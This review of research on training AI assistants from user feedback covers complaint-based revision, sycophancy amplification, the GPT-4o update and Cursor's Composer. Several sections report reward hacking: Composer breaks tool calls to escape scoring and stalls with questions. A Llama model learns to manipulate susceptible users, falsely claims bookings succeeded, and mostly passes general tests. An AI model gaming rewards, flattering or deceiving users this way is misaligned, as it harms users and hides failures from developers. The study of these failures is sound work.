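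*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proved that both probabilities can be recovered if each follows a logistic curve and the two curves have different parameters. The method relies on the assumed shape of the curves to separate the probabilities, so the estimates could be wrong if people behave differently. Someone also has to decide which curve belongs to which probability, because swapping the two leaves their product unchanged. For a company with access to its users, it is safer to ask a random sample of them about each kind of reply.

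### Learning from the content of complaints

A typed complaint may explain what was wrong with a response, which copying the response does not. Most non-neutral typed reactions are complaints. Peng and colleagues sorted 10,000 WildChat follow-up messages and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write one set of replies from the request alone and another from the request, the original reply and the complaint. A reward model then chose between them, sometimes with the complaint in its input and sometimes without it. The table also compares the original model's first reply with its next one, written after the complaint.

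| Comparison | Log | Wins when the judge saw the complaint | Wins when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the complaint, against GPT-4o-mini without it | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 48% | 19% |
| | WildChat | 44% | 9% |
| Original model's next reply, against its first | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 58% | 25% |
| | WildChat | 74% | 29% |

The judge's choices depended heavily on whether it was shown the user's complaint. But even when it was, it slightly preferred the replies that GPT-4o-mini had written without seeing the complaint. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complaint, because GPT-4o-mini saw the original reply only when it also saw the complaint. The original replies came from much weaker models, and GPT-4o-mini may have kept some of their faults while fixing the one the user mentioned.

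Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new replies at a time. They also tried KTO, which trains a model directly on praised and criticised replies without rewriting them. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users. The table shows the scores for models trained on WildChat data.

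| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised replies (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

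Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Training on GPT-4o-mini's replies to random requests, without any user reactions, raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points. New replies written using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, but both models did worse on WildBench with them than with new replies written without the complaints. The LMSYS-Chat-1M data showed a similar pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either.

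Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. The soup recipe shows how this could happen. The man asked for a version for two and mentioned grams only after he saw the list in cups. A first reply rewritten in grams would suit him, but training the assistant to give that reply to his first message would teach it to use grams for people who never asked for them.

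### A judge that doesn't know what was wrong

In September 2026, the team that developed the five-category scheme for reactions published *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. The paper argues that complaints help models, contrary to the view that they are too noisy to be useful, and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement.

In one test, the researchers took 500 difficult requests with strong answers and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each answer, each with a single error of a different type, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing step. Gemini also wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. Both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one by Liu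 and colleagues.

The other test used 1,000 real complaints from public logs. The researchers kept only complaints that would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the complaint reflects a personal preference and would be excluded. A model judged that 48% of the complaints passed this filter. A judge saw the complaint, or the correct fix for an inserted error, and decided whether each revision had solved the problem.

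| Test | Model revising | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge chose the fixed answer when only the complaint led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B with inserted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead.)

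Complaints helped in every row, and the smaller model gained more. Even a bare remark that something was wrong raised the fix rate by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared revisions written with and without the complaint, and was not shown the complaint itself, it often preferred the one that still had the error. The last column of the table reports these comparisons for the cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the error. Revisions written without the complaint contained more changes to style, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

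The researchers also found that a model is worse at judging errors it can't fix by itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare Qwen's fixed and unfixed answers. It chose the fixed one 88% of the time when it could have corrected the error without help, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. A developer who filters training data with an automatic judge could therefore discard the complaints that would teach the assistant the most.

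The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. The judge that scored the fixes checked whether a revision did what the complaint requested, which favours revisions written with access to the complaint. Human annotators agreed closely with this judge on inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but only slightly on real complaints (0.24, from 63 cases). Some of the "fixed" answers may therefore not have been better, and the other judge may have been right to reject them. The study also tested only revisions. It predicts that training on them would help too, but does not show this.

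### Letting the model reread its own reply

Another approach avoids both the detector and the reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the earlier reply. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and answers "I said YES or NO only." If the word "water" had a probability of 0.5 before the model saw the complaint and 0.05 afterwards, its training signal would be

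$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.5}\approx -2.3,$$

and training would make the word less likely. This resembles Cursor's targeted textual feedback, except that the user supplies the hint. When the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

The team trained several small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

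| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback conversations | Random WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, but they don't come from copying better answers, since older models wrote the logged replies. Training another model, Qwen3-4B, simply to imitate those replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The gain on IFEval doesn't depend on a judge's taste, because software checks whether each reply followed the instructions.

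This method still learns nothing from silent users. The team had to leave out about 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations because they had no second user message. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model towards harmful replies.

### When every message is a reaction

The largest improvement came from a task in which people had to react. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers play a game with an AI model. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them, a few at a time, while the model tried to select them. The person saw each selection and replied with comments such as "good" or "deselect the last one".

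After each round of about 330 games, the model classified the reactions to its own moves, and the researchers retrained it on the moves that drew positive reactions. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. To check that the players hadn't just become better at describing shapes, the researchers brought back the original model in the last round, and it won 33% of its games. Versions that also learned from negative reactions did worse. A negative reaction rules out only one of many possible wrong moves, so it doesn't identify the right one.

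The game avoids most of the problems found in ordinary logs. Players were paid to finish, so they didn't leave after a bad move, and they could see at once whether a selection was correct. Their reactions were simple enough for even a model that lost most of its games to classify. More than 90% of the reactions it called positive were positive or neutral, whereas the detector that Liu and colleagues used often mistook ordinary messages for feedback. The game also showed whether the model had won, so the researchers didn't need an automatic judge. However, the model learned only this game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

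### What happens when the user can't see the result?

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) varied some of these conditions with simulated users. Each night, a small shopping agent trained on the day's attempts that a detector had accepted based on the user's reaction. Some users thanked the agent and left even when it had bought nothing. One version of the detector classified this as praise, and three of five agents almost entirely stopped buying after their first night of training.

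Kongsilp then made the detector check whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result before it scored a reaction. The share of polite complaints and give-ups that it classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The detector might improve less on unfamiliar users, because Kongsilp had seen the earlier failure and the new labelling guide included an almost identical example. After two weeks, four of the five new agents scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 of agents trained on the true outcomes. But the stricter detector accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 those four agents had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

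In another test, the agents handled customer service, and the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the booking or order correctly. The detector identified their thanks accurately, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations it accepted. After training on those conversations, the larger of two agents completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true successes also lowered the score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks may not explain the whole decline. A better detector wouldn't have helped much, because the customers didn't know that the agent had failed.

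### Who should judge the repaired reply?

In ordinary conversations, users can see more than those customers could, but they want different things, and a judge that reads only the request can't take those differences into account. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a partial solution. A model summarises each user's preferences from earlier conversations, rewrites replies that drew a complaint, and discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original for that user. The score can then reflect that someone dislikes long answers or always wants metric units. But the same summary guides both the rewriting and the scoring, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

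A more direct test would show the person who complained both revisions, one written with their complaint and one without, unlabeled and in random order. Their choices would show whether the automatic judges were wrong, which the 63 annotated cases can't settle. The user's choice would be enough for matters of taste, but someone would also have to check factual answers, since a user can prefer the wrong one.

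## What happens when assistants are trained on user reactions?

Training an assistant on a reward model changes its replies, no matter how the developer has repaired the model, and users then react to the new replies. The next feedback log therefore reflects what the last round of training rewarded, so a bias that is hard to notice in one log can grow over several rounds.

### How training magnifies a small preference

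Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. An assistant starts with some probability $\pi_{\text{base}}$ of giving each possible reply $y$ to a request $x$. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely while keeping the assistant close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

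where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false statement 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it. People choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, so it scores 0.405 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. Each unit of $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Training pressure $\beta$ | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Assistant agrees |
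|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. The assistant ends up almost always agreeing because training maximizes the score rather than matching the 60–40 split.

Real replies of each kind vary in score, and Shapira and colleagues show that the outcome depends on which kind is more common among the highest-scoring replies. Under strong pressure, training could favor agreeing replies even if they scored lower on average, as long as a few scored extremely high. The outcome also depends on how often the assistant agreed with false claims before training. If it had done so only 0.1% of the time, a $\beta$ of 10 would have raised that to about 5%.

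The derived repair is the smallest penalty on agreement that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. In this example the penalty is 0.405. To apply it, a developer has to know which of the users' claims are false, and that is often the hard part.

The changed assistant also produces a less informative log. Once it agrees with users 96% of the time, they see few corrections, so the developer has little chance to learn that some of them valued being corrected. Those users may also have switched to another assistant.

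### An early test on BlenderBot's logs

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) showed how much a chatbot's behavior depends on which user reaction its developer rewards. They used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot 3 had sent to the public. For each type of reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would draw it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Selecting replies this way has a similar effect to training on the reactions, but a weaker one.

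Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled their faults. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the share they lost.

| Reaction rewarded | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
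| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding any user reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people reply when something provokes them. Rewarding long replies gave the biggest lead with crowdworkers but also produced more unfriendly messages. Rewarding joy as well as length cut controversial messages in half. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

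The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per method. If so, the rise to 24.5% could just barely be due to chance, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't. BlenderBot was also far weaker than today's assistants, so the choice of reaction matters more here than the exact rates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves explicit feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The update flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

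Several facts in OpenAI's account are well established because they concern its own decisions and test results. Besides the thumbs reward, the update included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The standard tests of the model's behaviour and the A/B test generally looked good, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

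By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less sure about the cause. It called its view that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal an "early assessment", and wrote that thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It describes no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. It had seen cases where information stored in memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

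The suspected mechanism is plausible because a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.405 higher than a correction. With the thumbs signal at half weight, correction scores about 0.1 higher overall. At full weight, agreement scores about 0.1 higher. If the assistant starts at 30% agreement and $\beta$ is 10, it ends at 14% agreement with half weight and 55% with full weight. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

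OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but press reports based on interviews with employees differ on this one point. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the problem. It also reports that users of the version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

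A return visit is as ambiguous as a thank-you, since people go back to both useful and flattering tools. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent, but it still tracks return visits. Some people remained attached to the agreeable GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, users protested that its successor was cold (Fortune, 2026), although only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

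### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

Real users lean towards agreeable replies, but not by much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how strongly each reply in three preference datasets validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% in the example above.

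Much of this agreement was appropriate, since many users were right. The gap between the two shares was 8.6 points overall, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the gap on such claims was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. The preference for agreeable replies therefore isn't a fixed feature of human judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people choosing a reply they personally like judge differently from people asked to consider a range of values.

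Ratings also can't explain all of the sycophancy in current models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. After learning to imitate good answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score on each of three tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

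This is good evidence against blaming preference data for sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about products that are repeatedly trained on their own users' ratings, because these models were not trained that way. On the opinion test, the models already agreed with users 80% to 92% of the time before preference training, so the rate had little room to rise. Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis also fits both findings, because training on ratings amplifies existing agreement.

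### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, which trains its coding model Composer on customers' live reactions, runs each new version through coding tests before release. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

These are real customers' reactions, and both measures improved. However, response time also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers alone may have prevented some complaints. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many users took part.

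Cursor also found two ways the model had raised its reward without doing better work. One involved the software tools Composer calls to edit files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

An invented set of 100 requests shows the effect. The model succeeds on 90% of 60 easy requests and 20% of 40 hard ones.

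| What the model does | Real successes | Requests scored | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every request | 62 | 100 | 62% |
| Breaks the call on hard requests, which the developer discards | 54 | 60 | 90% |
| Breaks the call on hard requests, which the developer counts as failures | 54 | 100 | 54% |

The measured rate rises from 62% to 90% while customers get eight fewer working results. In earlier examples of feedback missing not at random, users decided which cases got a reaction, but here the model's behaviour determined which cases received a score. Training favoured behaviour that kept likely failures from being scored. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. If a success scores 1 and a failure −1, attempting a hard request scores −0.6 on average. A broken call scored 0 before the fix and −1 after it, so attempting the request became the better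 choice.

The other evasion was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't simply punish all such questions because some are useful, but the reward function never discouraged asking too many. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline on a monitoring chart and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it doesn't describe the new formula.

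Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real customers notice when their work isn't done, and each evasion then serves as a bug report. This argument is fair for code, which either runs or doesn't. But flattery and confident errors don't show up as broken tool calls or a falling edit rate, and they may please the users they affect.

### When people approve of what doesn't help them

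*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A classifier flagged conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment to the assistant, or act against their own values. In all three categories, the flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall.

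Approval also stayed above average in conversations where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. It fell well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgments in ways the classifier marked as harmful to them, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who still believe a false story have no reason to press thumbs down, unlike users who regret sending a message Claude drafted.

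The ratings can't show that the harmful element caused the approval, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more restrained reply. Severe cases were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use.

A further test used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The team generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, then let the reward model choose among them. Stronger selection neither raised nor substantially lowered the share of disempowering replies, so this reward model was safer than raw thumbs ratings would suggest but did little to correct the problem.

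Experiments can hold the user's situation constant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

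Two hundred people then each discussed three debatable policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified one. The agreeable versions were rated no higher than the unmodified one. In another experiment, 198 people used an assistant to improve emails, and the final emails were about equally good with every version.

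Users may have rated the accuracy-first assistant lower for its tone, which its instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree. The policy discussions had no right answers, so users there weren't preferring wrong answers to correct ones. Still, the experiments show that a developer choosing among these versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one.

People also pick agreeable assistants when they have tried the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood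 them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the agreeable assistant rated their conversations as more helpful than those who used the neutral one did, but ended up less satisfied with their real-world social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, but a thumbs rating at the end of a conversation would have favored the agreeable assistant. A second step removed affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies, which may have made it colder than a well-designed neutral assistant would be.

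### Learning which users to manipulate

When a model can tell users apart, it can learn to give harmful replies to the few who reward them, even if most users don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs ratings from simulated users, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. Some of the users talked to it as a therapist about problems such as drug use. Only 2% were susceptible, meaning they approved when the model encouraged their worst impulses. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

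Training on user reactions can teach an assistant to target susceptible users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose ordinary users give sensible advice an average score of 1 and harmful encouragement 0, while susceptible users give them 0.5 and 1. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.99, and giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users raises it to 1.00. That gain would be hard to notice in the overall average. But training compares replies to the same kind of user, and susceptible users score the harmful reply twice as high as the sensible one.

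In another of their tests, a trip-booking tool failed. Simulated users reacted badly when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. As in Kongsilp's customer-service test, the users couldn't see whether the assistant had succeeded.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour towards susceptible users, even when that data made up three quarters of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in several settings. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. The manipulative models usually showed few problems on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity,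 and when 2% of users were susceptible, their results did not differ from the original model's.

The experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens in products, because Williams and colleagues used simulated users that they designed to be exploitable. It does show that an average over all users can miss the problem. Current assistants also have more information to work with than these models did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, inserting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without any further training.

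### Why developers still use these signals

Training on user reactions can improve an assistant. Composer's customers kept more of its edits, and BlenderBot became more popular and less controversial when trained on the best-chosen signal. The gain was much larger in Chen and colleagues' shape game, where players could see every move.

Users also notice things that laboratory tests leave out. Jackson and colleagues argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, who has habits, half-explained goals and a project the model has never seen. OpenAI still says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped it recognise the sycophantic update within two days of release.

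Developers therefore try to keep the signal but limit its influence. They can combine it with other rewards, as OpenAI does with correctness and safety. They can also repair the reward model before using it, for example with ImplicitRM, or protect it from trolls. Cursor uses targeted textual feedback to correct specific mistakes. Combined rewards work only while the other signals remain strong enough, and the April update suggests that developers may not notice when those signals become too weak.

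The other main safeguard is testing before release. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, run an opt-in early trial with users, and block a launch over problems such as deception or poor reliability even when A/B results look good. Letting testers' judgment outweigh A/B results addresses the mistake it made in April, when its testers had doubts that the measurements didn't capture. But people can only test for faults they have thought of, and Williams and colleagues' models passed tests for faults much like the ones they had.
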